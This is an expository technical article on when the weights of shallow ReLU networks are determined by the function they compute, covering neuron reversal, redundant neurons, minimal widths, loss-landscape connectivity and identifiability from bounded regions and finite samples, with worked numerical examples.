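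ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The arrows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to zero. The three breaklines all pass through the origin, and one might suspect that the reversal depends on this coincidence. It does not. Ramakrishnan's pair of three-neuron networks uses the same three directions but moves the breaklines apart:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

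and

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The input weight vectors in the network with constant −6 are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero. Its biases sum to −4 and its output weights are all 1, so reversing all three neurons changes the constant from −6 to −10. The original and reversed networks both output −6 at (0, 0), −4 at (4, 0) and −3 at (−3, −2).

The breaklines enclose a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Inside it, all three neurons output zero in the network with constant −6 and are active in the network with constant −10. The floor of the valley is similar.

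Ramakrishnan presents this pair as a counterexample to a lemma in the work of Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, who credit it to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. A hidden symmetry is any way of changing the weights without changing the function, other than reordering and positive rescaling. The lemma gives conditions under which a ReLU network of any depth has none. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, they come down to three requirements:

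- The breaklines are in general position, so no two are parallel and no three meet at a point.
- The function has a different formula on each side of every breakline, at least near certain crossing points.
- The set of inputs where the output is zero crosses every breakline, and does so cleanly.

Ramakrishnan's networks meet all of these conditions. Their breaklines form a triangle, so they are in general position. The seven regions have seven different formulas, including the constant −6 inside the triangle. The output is zero along a hexagon around the triangle, which crosses each breakline twice. For example, it crosses the breakline x₁ + x₂ = 2 at (−7, 9) and (9, −7). The lemma therefore implies that the weights can be recovered up to order and scale, but the two networks differ by more than that.

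The requirements concern where the breaklines run and how the function behaves around them. A reversal changes neither, so such requirements cannot rule out a reversal unless they also constrain the sum of the arrows.

Grigsby and colleagues formally define a network as having no bias in the last layer, while Ramakrishnan's example needs output constants of −6 and −10, which complicates the comparison. But the proof of Grigsby and colleagues' main theorem adjusts the last layer's biases, so it works only if the lemma holds with an output constant.

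The main theorem still appears to hold for networks with at least two inputs. It states that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of settings with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan's results establish this for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar have since proved a more general theorem, which requires only that the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Their definition of a generic setting includes a condition on products of weight matrices. With one hidden layer and one output, this condition requires that no non-empty set of arrows sums to zero, which excludes Ramakrishnan's pair.

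Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the lemma's conditions at least guarantee local identifiability, meaning that the only equivalent settings nearby are rescaled ones. For one hidden layer, the canonical description is enough to answer this. If each neuron has its own breakline, an equivalent setting either multiplies a neuron's input weights by a positive factor or reverses them, and a small change to the weights cannot reverse them. Reversed copies are therefore isolated from each other, as reorderings of the neurons are, and functional dimension cannot detect either. Grigsby and colleagues estimate functional dimension at random initial weights to judge how often networks have hidden symmetries, but such an estimate would miss every reversal.

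### What the uniqueness theorems say

Petzka and colleagues had already stated the correct condition in 2020. They first simplify a network by removing neurons that contribute nothing or only a constant, and by merging neurons that are positive multiples of each other. Their theorem applies to two simplified networks that compute the same function. If, within each network, no two neurons share a breakline and no non-empty set of neurons has a constant sum Σ v_j(w_j·x + b_j), then reordering and positive rescaling turn one network into the other.

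The sum Σ v_j(w_j·x + b_j) is constant exactly when Σ v_j w_j = 0, which is the condition on arrows. A companion theorem covers networks that don't meet this condition. If we allow a separate linear term, any two simplified networks that compute the same function are related by some combination of reordering, rescaling and reversal.

The same paper contains a less symmetrical example, in which three neurons of a four-neuron network can be reversed. Those three are

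2·ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₂).

Their arrows are (2, 0), (−2, −1) and (0, 1). Reversing them adds 1 to the output constant. Their breaklines also form a triangle, so an example of reversal without three lines meeting at one point was published three years before the lemma.

Ramakrishnan classifies equivalent networks by subtracting one from the other. The difference is a shallow network with twice as many neurons, and the two networks are equivalent exactly when it computes zero. Ramakrishnan shows that this can happen in only two ways. After simplification, either no neurons are left, or the remaining neurons form pairs ReLU(z_i) − ReLU(−z_i) whose values z_i add up, together with the constant, to zero. In the planar example, the three values x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1 add up to −4, which cancels the difference between the output constants, −6 − (−10) = 4.

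The classification leads to the theorem that settings with no extra freedom are dense. Ramakrishnan also proves that the exceptional settings all satisfy at least one of a finite list of polynomial equations, so they form a set of measure zero and identifiable settings are generic. This is a stronger result than density, because a dense set can still have measure zero, as the fractions do among the real numbers.

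The proof assumes that every neuron has a non-zero output weight and its own breakline, and that the sum of the vectors β_j v_j w_j is never zero when each coefficient β_j is 0, 1 or −1 and at least one is not 0. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the exact condition restricts the coefficients to 0 and 1.

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is identifiable even though it fails the sufficient condition. It fails because both arrows are 1, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. But a set of neurons can be reversed only if its arrows add up to zero, and the possible sums here are 1, 1 and 2, so no set can be reversed.

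Reversing a neuron changes the sign of its arrow, so a sum with some coefficients equal to −1 tests a network in which the corresponding neurons are reversed. Ramakrishnan's condition requires all 2^h choices of active sides for the given breaklines and kinks to leave different linear terms. The exact condition requires only that the network's own choice leave a different linear term from every other choice. ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) has the same breaklines and kinks as the valley, and it fails Ramakrishnan's stricter condition because the two versions of the valley coincide.

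The stricter condition does not weaken a theorem about generic settings, because the settings it excludes still have measure zero. To examine a particular network, one should use the exact condition. There are seven sets to check with three neurons and 1,023 with ten. For one input, this check is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so a test that is quick for every wide network is unlikely to exist.

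### Several outputs

If a network has several outputs, each neuron has a separate arrow for each output. The outputs share the same hidden neurons, so a set of neurons can be reversed only if its arrows cancel for every output.

Suppose the silent version of the valley has a second output, g(x) = ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1). For g the arrows are −1 and 2, which sum to 1. Reversing both neurons would preserve the valley but not g, since

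g(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) + x − 2,

and the network has no place for the extra x. The pair of outputs therefore fixes the active sides, although the valley alone does not.

In Ramakrishnan's planar example, suppose a second output uses the three neurons with output weights p, q and r. Its arrows sum to (p − q, p − r), which is zero only if p, q and r are equal. The reversal is therefore possible only if the second output is a multiple of the original one plus a constant, and so carries no new information.

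### Equal functions with different surroundings

Reversed networks compute the same function, but small changes to their weights have different effects. If the output weight of the right-facing neuron increases from 1 to 1.1, the graph of the silent version of the valley changes only beyond x = 1, where it becomes steeper. In the active version, the same increase also tilts the valley floor.

This matters in singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of learning developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theory describes how the posterior (the probability that Bayes' rule gives to each setting, given the data) spreads over a model's settings when many of them compute the same function. Two equivalent settings fit the data equally well, but if one has more settings around it that fit almost as well, the region around it receives more of the posterior. In shallow ReLU networks, reversal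 can split the best settings into separate pieces, which researchers can compare using the theory.

The valley is small enough for a direct calculation. Fix the two input weights at −1 and 1, so that the model is

v₁·ReLU(b₁ − x) + v₂·ReLU(x + b₂) + c.

The silent version has (v₁, b₁, v₂, b₂, c) = (1, 0, 1, −1, 0), and the active version has (1, 1, 1, 0, −1). No other setting of these five numbers gives the valley.

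For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 2, the mean squared error near each version is approximately a quadratic function of the errors in the five numbers. The determinant of this quadratic, which measures how steeply the mean squared error rises overall, is three times as large for the active version. This makes sense because an error in an output weight affects two-thirds of the inputs in the active version and only one-third in the silent version.

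The volume of nearby settings that fit to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it is √3 (about 1.7) times as large around the silent version. With a flat prior and plenty of data with Gaussian noise, about 63% of the posterior lies near the silent version and 37% near the active one. These percentages depend on the inputs and the prior, but they show that equivalent settings need not be equally probable.

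### Why "generic" does not settle the matter

If we draw a network's initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the arrows do not cancel exactly. But training moves the network towards a target function, and some targets require the arrows to cancel.

The sum of all the arrows in a network equals the sum of the function's gradients at two distant points on opposite sides of every breakline. If the function is symmetric about some centre, as the valley is about x = 0.5, these gradients are opposite and sum to zero. If the function stays between fixed bounds for all inputs, like the ramp, both gradients are zero. Any shallow ReLU network that computes such a function exactly can therefore be reversed as a whole. These networks make up a set of measure zero, but people often want a network to learn a symmetric or bounded function.

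Reversing the whole network sometimes only reorders its neurons. In ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, it swaps the two neurons. When the reversed neurons can't be matched one-to-one with the originals, as with the valley and the ramp, the result is a different network.

A trained network usually matches its target only approximately, so we should expect arrows that nearly cancel. Petzka and colleagues note that approximate degeneracies can also have effects. If the arrows of a set sum to a small vector s, reversing the set and adjusting the output constant changes the function by exactly −s·x. For inputs of length at most R, the size of this change is at most R times the length of s.

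Suppose training produces a slightly uneven valley, 1.01·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1). Its arrows are −1.01 and 1, so it is identifiable. Its reversed counterpart, 1.01·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, differs from it by 0.01x, which is at most 0.1 in size for inputs between −10 and 10. Yet every input weight has the opposite sign, and on the valley floor both neurons are inactive in the first network and active in the second. If the data contain noise of size 1, it would take many observations to tell which network produced them.

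Near-coincidences also become unavoidable as networks grow. A network of 20 neurons with one input, separate breaklines and kinks of size at most 1 has 1,048,576 possible choices of active sides. The slopes of the linear terms that these choices leave all lie in an interval of length at most 20, so two of them must differ by less than 0.00002. The two corresponding networks have the same breaklines and kinks, but at least one neuron faces the opposite way. With suitable output constants, their outputs differ by less than 0.0002 for every input between −10 and 10.

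## Networks with more neurons than breaklines

Even when neurons can be reversed, the function fixes their output signs as long as each has a breakline to itself. This is no longer guaranteed when a network has more neurons than its function has breaklines. The simplest case has two copies of one neuron:

2·ReLU(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output weights 3 and −1 could equally be 1 and 1, or 52 and −50, since the function depends only on their sum. Someone reading the weights would correctly say that the neuron with output weight −1 lowers the output, but nothing in the function corresponds to that description.

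### Neurons that a network could do without

Copies don't have to look alike. Two neurons are copies in this sense whenever the input weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Ramakrishnan gives an example with three inputs and no biases, in which two neurons merge into one:

2·ReLU(4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃) + 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 11·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

A neuron can also be redundant on its own. If its output weight is zero, its input weights and bias can take any values. If its input weights are all zero, it contributes the same number at every input. For example, with bias 3 and output weight 2, it adds 2·ReLU(3) = 6 everywhere, so we could remove it and add 6 to the output constant instead. If its input weights are all zero and its bias is negative, it contributes nothing, so its output weight can take any value.

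The settings that compute a given function may not form a smooth surface. Dereich and Kassing give the example of the one-neuron network v·ReLU(wx + b) + c, which computes zero when either v = c = 0, with w and b free, or w = 0 and c = −v·ReLU(b), with v and b free. Each case gives a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of settings, and the two surfaces cross where v, w and c are all zero. Some proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the best settings form a smooth surface, which fails at such a crossing. Dereich and Kassing restrict their study to minimal networks for this reason.

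Removing idle neurons and merging copies does not always produce a minimal network. Petzka and colleagues give a network of six neurons, all of them active somewhere, that computes zero:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = 0.

The six neurons form three opposite pairs. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the pairs compute x₁, x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂), which sum to zero at every input. At (3, −1), for example, the six neurons contribute 3, 0, 0, −1, −2 and 0. Each neuron is active on a different half of the plane, so there are no copies to merge. One could multiply all six output weights by 1,000 and add the neurons to any other two-input network without changing that network's function.

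Ramakrishnan also provides a short program that removes idle neurons and merges copies. It would leave all six neurons of the zero network in place.

### Open signs with no neuron to spare

In the zero network the opposite pairs are useless, but elsewhere they can do necessary work. For any output weights α and β,

α·ReLU(z) + β·ReLU(−z) = (α + β)·ReLU(z) − βz.

Two neurons that share a breakline and face opposite ways therefore act like a single neuron with kink α + β plus a linear term. A shallow ReLU network has no separate linear term, so some functions need such a pair.

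One of them is

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5x.

Its slope is −0.5 up to x = 0, then 0.5 up to x = 1, and 1.5 after that. A two-neuron network would need one neuron with kink 1 at each bend. If both face right, the slope still to add is −0.5. Reversing either neuron adds 1 to this number, so the four choices of active sides leave −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. None of these is zero, and the function therefore needs at least three neurons. Four different three-neuron networks compute it:

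| Breakline with two neurons | The other neuron faces | Network |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | right | 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) |
| x = 0 | left | 1.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 |
| x = 1 | right | ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − x) − 0.5 |
| x = 1 | left | ReLU(−x) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(1 − x) + 0.5 |

The function equals 1 at x = −2, 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 3.5 at x = 3. At these points, the network with no output constant gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 0.25 and 1.5 + 0 + 2 = 3.5. The network with output constant −1 gives 0 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 1, 0.75 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.25 and 4.5 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 3.5. The other two networks give the same values. Up to reordering and rescaling, these four are the only solutions with three neurons.

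The neuron ReLU(−x) appears in both networks that have two neurons at x = 0, with the same input weight, breakline and active side. Its output weight is 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, so it raises the output for negative x in the first and lowers it in the second. Neither network has more neurons than it needs, since no two-neuron network computes f.

We can turn one of these networks into the other by reversing the neuron at x = 1 and adding the linear term x − 1 to compensate. We include the −1 in the output constant and use the pair at x = 0 to add the x, increasing the weight of ReLU(x) by 1 and decreasing the weight of ReLU(−x) by 1.

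Unlike with copies that face the same way, we cannot gradually shift output weight between the neurons in an opposite pair without changing the function. Once the other neuron is fixed, the kink determines α + β and the slope determines β, so the four solutions are isolated from each other, apart from the usual rescaling. At least one of the pair's output weights must have the same sign as the kink, because the two weights, measured as kinks, add up to it.

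The same mechanism can leave the sizes of the neurons' kinks open, even after we remove the effect of rescaling. Replace −0.5x with 100x, so that the function is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 100x. Two of its four minimal networks are

101·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)

and

ReLU(x) + 101·ReLU(x − 1) − 100·ReLU(1 − x) + 100.

Both networks give 203 at x = 2 and −100 at x = −1. The function's slope changes by the same amount at 0 and 1, but one network has two large neurons at 0 and a small one at 1, while the other has a small neuron at 0 and two large ones at 1. The large weights produce the function's overall trend, which isn't tied to any particular point, so the large neurons can be placed at either bend.

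### A pair that can sit anywhere

With one input, a pair on an existing breakline can always supply the missing slope. With two inputs, the missing linear term also has a direction, and it may not match any breakline. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + x₂.

This function has a single breakline, x₁ = 0. A pair on that breakline can only supply multiples of x₁, so it cannot produce x₂. A single neuron placed on another line would create a crease that f doesn't have. The function therefore needs two neurons in addition to ReLU(x₁), and their kinks must cancel:

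f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − r) − ReLU(r − x₂) + r.

This holds for every number r. At (1, 2) with r = 5, the right side is 1 + 0 − 3 + 5 = 3, and with r = 0 it is 1 + 2 − 0 + 0 = 3. We can slide the pair's breakline x₂ = r to any position parallel to x₂ = 0 and compensate by adjusting only the output constant. The two neurons together only pass x₂ on to the output, so the function's slope doesn't change as x₂ crosses r, even though with r = 5 the weights look like those of a network that detects when x₂ exceeds 5.

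The direction of the pair is not fixed either. Reversing ReLU(x₁) leaves x₁ to add, so the pair must now supply x₁ + x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − r) − ReLU(r − x₁ − x₂) + r.

At (−3, 2) with r = 1, this gives 3 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 2, as it should. The pair's direction changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Each neuron in one network depends on a single input, while two of the three neurons in the other depend on the sum of both inputs. Both networks have the minimum number of neurons.

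### The theorem: n, n + 1 or n + 2 neurons

Dereich and Kassing prove that these examples cover every possibility. If a shallow ReLU network computes a function with n breaklines, where n is at least 1, the smallest network that computes it has n, n + 1 or n + 2 neurons.

To find out which, place one neuron with the right kink on each breakline and choose its active side. This can be done in 2ⁿ ways. Each choice leaves a linear term to add, and its slope vector (the *leftover*) decides the matter:

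- **n neurons** are enough if some choice has a leftover of zero. The solutions correspond to the choices for which this happens, and reversal turns any of them into any other.
- **n + 1 neurons** are needed if no leftover is zero but at least one is perpendicular to a breakline, as (1, 0) is to x₁ = 0. The extra neuron then forms an opposite pair on that breakline. There is one solution for each way of choosing a breakline to double and active sides for the other neurons, as long as the leftover is perpendicular to the doubled breakline.
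- **n + 2 neurons** are needed in all remaining cases. Each of the 2ⁿ choices of active sides gives a solution with a free-position pair, and there may be further solutions in which two of the function's breaklines each have an opposite pair.

Three functions with the same two breaklines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, illustrate the three cases:

| Function | Leftovers | Neurons needed | Solutions, up to order and scale |
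|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + x₁ | (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | 4 | 4 with a free-position pair, 1 without |

With x₁ added, the only solution is 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Placing two neurons on x₂ = 0 instead would require a leftover that is a multiple of (0, 1), and there is none. All the weights are therefore identifiable even though two neurons share a breakline, so an opposite pair doesn't always leave a sign undetermined.

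With x₁ + x₂ added, the solution that has no free-position pair is

2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

and one of the other four is

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − r) − ReLU(r − x₁ − x₂) + r.

Both networks give 3 at (−1, 2). The function is the sum of one part that depends only on x₁ and another that depends only on x₂. The network with two opposite pairs on the axes has the same structure, but the network with the free-position pair has two neurons that each depend on both inputs.

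Dereich and Kassing also describe the shape of the set of solutions. A free-position family for this function has five dimensions, one for each of the four neurons' scales and one for r. If we count different orderings separately, the four families form 4! × 4 = 96 connected pieces. The solution with pairs on both axes has only four dimensions, one for each scale, and its orderings form another 24 pieces.

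With one input, the leftover slope is a single number, and two neurons with opposite active sides on any breakline can supply it. A function with at least one bend therefore never needs n + 2 neurons. If it needs n + 1, we can double any of the n breaklines and choose the active sides of the other n − 1 neurons freely. This gives n·2ⁿ⁻¹ solutions, which is one for a single bend, four for two and 5,120 for ten. For example, the only way to write ReLU(x) + 2x with two neurons is 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x).

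The theorem does not cover straight lines, which have no breakline. Even with one input, a straight line needs two neurons, as in x = ReLU(x − r) − ReLU(r − x) + r, where r is again arbitrary.

A network with randomly drawn weights almost never has two neurons on one breakline, so its function almost always falls into the n-neuron case. If we instead draw the function at random, choosing its breaklines, kinks and linear term independently from continuous distributions, then with probability one no leftover is exactly zero. The function then needs n + 1 neurons if it has one input and n + 2 if it has two or more. Shared breaklines are therefore typical when one starts with a function to be computed, though they are rare in randomly drawn networks.

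### How spare neurons join separate solutions

Most of the solutions so far have been isolated from each other, like the orderings of a minimal network. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that adding one neuron can connect them. They assume a smooth activation function and a minimal network whose best setting of the weights is unique up to reordering the neurons. A minimal network with r neurons has r! isolated best settings, which all become part of one connected set when a single neuron is added.

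The path from one ordering to another uses two kinds of redundant neuron. Suppose that neuron A has input weight 2 and output weight 5, and that the spare neuron B has input weight 7 and output weight 0. Three steps exchange them:

1. Move B's input weight from 7 to 2. The function doesn't change, because B's output weight is zero.
2. A and B are now copies, so shift the output weight from A to B until A has 0 and B has 5.
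3. Move A's input weight from 2 to 7, which again has no effect.

B now computes what A computed before, and A is the spare neuron. Repeating such exchanges can put the neurons in any order. Şimşek and colleagues count 60 flat pieces in the connected set when one spare neuron is added to a minimal network of three. In 24 of them, one neuron has output weight zero, and in the other 36, two neurons are copies of each other.

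They also looked for redundant neurons in trained networks. They trained 50 networks of ten neurons on data generated by a network of four neurons, using a smooth activation function chosen to satisfy the conditions of one of their theorems. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the four original neurons or part of a group with no net effect. For example, 34 neurons had an output weight of zero, and 54 had a partner with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. So copies and cancelling neurons occur in practice, at least in small networks trained to near-zero loss.

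Training can fail to reach a perfect solution even when the solutions form a connected set. In another experiment with a four-neuron target, training networks with one spare neuron reached a perfect solution from only some of 50 random starting points, while training networks of 45 neurons did so consistently. Şimşek and colleagues link the failures to saddle points (settings where the loss is flat but not minimal), which greatly outnumber the perfect solutions when there are few spare neurons.

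Their theorem excludes ReLU because of rescaling, but the three-step exchange still works for ReLU. It needs only zero output weights and copies, and rescaled versions of a neuron are already connected. The difficulty is reversal. In a tanh network, one spare neuron also connects settings that differ by a sign flip, because a neuron and its flipped version compute the same thing and can trade output weight as copies do. A ReLU neuron and its reversed version are not copies, so a spare neuron cannot connect settings that differ by a reversal in this way. Zhao and colleagues accordingly summarise the theorem as a result about minimal tanh networks, and name a 2023 paper by Farrugia-Roberts as an extension that describes the equivalent settings of tanh networks more fully.

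For one kind of ReLU network, a single spare neuron is still enough to connect all the best settings. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, study networks with one input, no hidden biases and no output constant, fitted to data with both positive and negative inputs. Every neuron then bends at zero, and the best-fitting function has one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Under mild conditions on the data, one neuron cannot produce both slopes. Two neurons give exactly two connected sets of best settings, one for each ordering of the neurons, and three or more give a single connected set. Without biases, reversing both neurons only exchanges their roles, so it adds no new solutions for the spare neuron to connect.

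Biases change the result. Consider the valley, ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1), whose reversed version is ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1. Let right-facing neurons contribute p of the kink at 0 and q of the kink at 1, so that left-facing neurons contribute 1 − p and 1 − q. Suppose that no neurons elsewhere contribute a linear term, which is always true with three neurons. The slope to the far left, −(1 − p) − (1 − q), must equal −1, so p + q = 1. The original version has p = 0, q = 1, and the reversed version has p = 1, q = 0.

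Any continuous path between them has to pass through p = ½, where q is also ½. At that point both breaklines need a right-facing and a left-facing neuron, which makes four. A network of three neurons cannot get across, so the valley's two versions remain separate despite the spare neuron. With four neurons a direct path exists, in which t increases from 0 to 1:

(1 − t)·[ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)] + t·[ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1].

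The same calculation gives a different answer for ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5x. This function's slope to the far left is −0.5, so p + q = 1.5. The four minimal networks are the points on this line where p or q is 0 or 1, because one of the four possible neurons then has an output weight of zero. A network with four neurons can move along the whole line, so a single spare neuron connects every solution, including those with different output signs.

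The path for the valley takes a weighted average of the outputs of two networks that compute the same function, so every point on the path computes that function too. Any two equivalent networks of h neurons are therefore connected within a network of 2h neurons, which has room for both. Fewer neurons are often enough, because any neuron the two networks share is needed only once.

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) find a similar sum of widths in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, which studies shallow ReLU networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty fixes each neuron's scale, so a solution can be a single isolated point. At m*, the smallest width that reaches the best possible result, there are finitely many best settings of the weights. Adding one neuron creates a continuous set of them, but isolated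 ones can remain up to a larger width, M*. The best settings are certain to form one connected set only once the width reaches m* + M*, or one more than the number of training examples if that is smaller. Kim and colleagues point out that the uniqueness assumption behind the one-neuron result of Şimşek and colleagues does not hold for these networks.

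## Inputs from a limited region, finite samples and a second hidden layer

The equalities so far hold for every possible input, but data usually cover only a limited range. If every x in a data set lies between −1 and 1, nobody can use it to tell apart

2·ReLU(x + 3) and ReLU(2x + 4) + 2,

because both equal 2x + 6 on that range. Their breaklines lie at −3 and −2, and their outputs differ only to the left of −2. At x = −4, for example, the outputs are 0 and 2.

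If a neuron's breakline misses the data region, the neuron is either silent on the whole region or active on all of it. A silent neuron contributes nothing, so its output weight could be anything. An always-active neuron contributes v(w·x + b), which is a straight line or a flat plane, and the data fix only the sum of all such contributions and the output constant. For x between −1 and 1, all three of these networks compute 2x + 1:

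- 3·ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 5)
- 2·ReLU(x + 4) − 7
- −ReLU(−2x + 5) + 6

They differ in the number of neurons, the output signs and the active sides.

Always-active neurons also affect what the data reveal about the other neurons. Over the whole line, a shallow ReLU network has no separate linear term, and this is what usually prevents reversal. On a limited region, an always-active neuron can supply one. Take ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x + 5). Its arrows v_j w_j are 1 and 0.5, and no selection of them sums to zero, so the function on the whole line fixes both active sides. But for every x above −5,

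ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x + 5) = ReLU(−x) + 1.5·ReLU(x + 5) − 5.

Both sides equal 2 at x = −1 and 4 at x = 1. From data between −1 and 1, we can therefore tell that the function's slope changes by 1 at x = 0, but not which side the neuron there is active on. The same ambiguity arises with several inputs, because a neuron with any input weights is active over the whole region if its bias is large enough.

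### When a bounded region is enough

Inputs from a bounded region can be enough to identify a network if the region includes part of every breakline. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, by Pierre Stock and Rémi Gribonval, shows that for a shallow network, there is a bounded region that is enough to identify a setting among all settings with the same number of neurons if and only if no two neurons share a breakline and no non-empty set of arrows sums to zero.

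Their region is a collection of small balls, one for each neuron, each centred on a point of that neuron's breakline and small enough to miss the other breaklines. Suppose a second network with the same number of neurons agrees with f on every ball. Since f bends inside each ball, the second network must have a neuron with the same breakline. The breaklines are all different, so matching them uses every neuron in the second network, and none is left to add a linear term from outside the balls. The kinks then also agree, and the condition on the arrows rules out any difference in active sides.

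The argument assumes that the second network has no extra neurons. It also requires a region that suits the network, so an observer would need to know roughly where the breaklines are before choosing the region.

Shared breaklines cause more trouble on a bounded region than on the whole input space. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, is identifiable from the whole line even though its two neurons share a breakline. But for x between −10 and 10,

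|x| = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10.

At x = −4, the right side is 0 − 6 + 10 = 4. One neuron now produces the whole kink, while the other's kink has moved to the edge of the region, so that neuron adds only a slope inside it. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a similar alternative for any larger region. Stock and Gribonval use |x| as their example of a network that is identifiable from the whole line but not from any bounded part of it.

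### Local identifiability from finitely many points

A finite data set leaves gaps even inside the region it covers. Local identifiability is easier to achieve than global identifiability because it compares a parameter setting only with nearby settings. A setting is locally identifiable from a set of inputs if, for some ε > 0, the only changes of less than ε to each weight and bias that preserve the outputs on that set are rescalings of neurons.

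Stock and Gribonval prove that if a shallow network with d inputs and h neurons has no idle neurons and no shared breaklines, it is locally identifiable from some set of at most (d + 1)(h + 1) points. The points lie in h + 1 suitably chosen regions between the breaklines, with d + 1 points in each, enough to determine an affine function there.

For the valley, ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1), the bound is six points, two on each straight piece. A small enough change to the weights moves neither breakline past any of these points. The outputs on the valley floor therefore determine c. The outputs on each slope determine the products v·w and v·b for the neuron that is active there, so only that neuron's scale remains undetermined. The reversed network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, gives the same six outputs, but this is consistent with local identifiability because its weights are far from the original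 ones.

The choice of points can matter a great deal. For any positive t, the network

ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(−x − t) + t

equals |x| everywhere except between −t and t, where it is flat at height t. If a finite sample does not include 0, we can choose t small enough for the flat part to fall between the sample points. No such sample makes |x| locally identifiable, however many points it has. A sample that includes 0 would detect this change, because the output there rises from 0 to t, and Stock and Gribonval show that some finite samples containing 0 do make |x| locally identifiable.

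### Can a finite sample determine the function?

Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, drop the restriction to nearby settings and ask whether finitely many outputs can determine a network's function among all minimal networks with the same number of neurons. The answer depends on whether we choose the sample before or after we know the network.

If we choose it beforehand, no finite sample works for every network. For at least two inputs and at least two neurons, Xia and Xu prove that any finite set of points leaves some pair of minimal networks of the same width that agree on the set and differ elsewhere. Suppose the sample is (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−3, 2). The line x₂ = 0 misses all three points. We place two breaklines close to it, tilted by equal amounts in opposite directions:

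ReLU(x₂ + εx₁) + ReLU(x₂ − εx₁).

Let ε be 0.1 in one network and 0.2 in the other. At (0, 1) and (−3, 2) both neurons are active, so the tilts cancel and each network outputs 2x₂, which is 2 at the first point and 4 at the second. At (2, −1) both neurons are inactive. The two networks agree on all three sample points, but at (5, 0) they output 0.5 and 1 respectively. Adding more points to the finite sample doesn't remove the ambiguity, because some line always misses them all and the tilts can be as small as necessary.

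For tanh networks of each width and number of inputs, Xia and Xu construct a single finite sample that distinguishes every pair of minimal networks with different functions. With two inputs and two neurons, the sample has 464 points. The construction works because, along any line, the difference between two tanh networks of h neurons has fewer than 2²ʰ zeros unless it is zero along the whole line. Multiplying out the denominators turns this difference into a sum of at most 2²ʰ exponentials, and such a sum has fewer zeros than terms unless it is zero everywhere. The difference between two ReLU networks, by contrast, can be zero at every sample point and non-zero only in a thin wedge between those points.

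If we know the ReLU network first, a finite sample can be enough. For a network with h neurons, d inputs and no shared breaklines, Xia and Xu construct a set of (2h + 2)·h·d points that separates its function from that of every other minimal network with h neurons. They illustrate the construction with

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

for which the formula gives 24 points. These lie on four lines, six to a line. Each line crosses the two breaklines at different places, which divides it into three straight stretches, and the sample has two points on each stretch.

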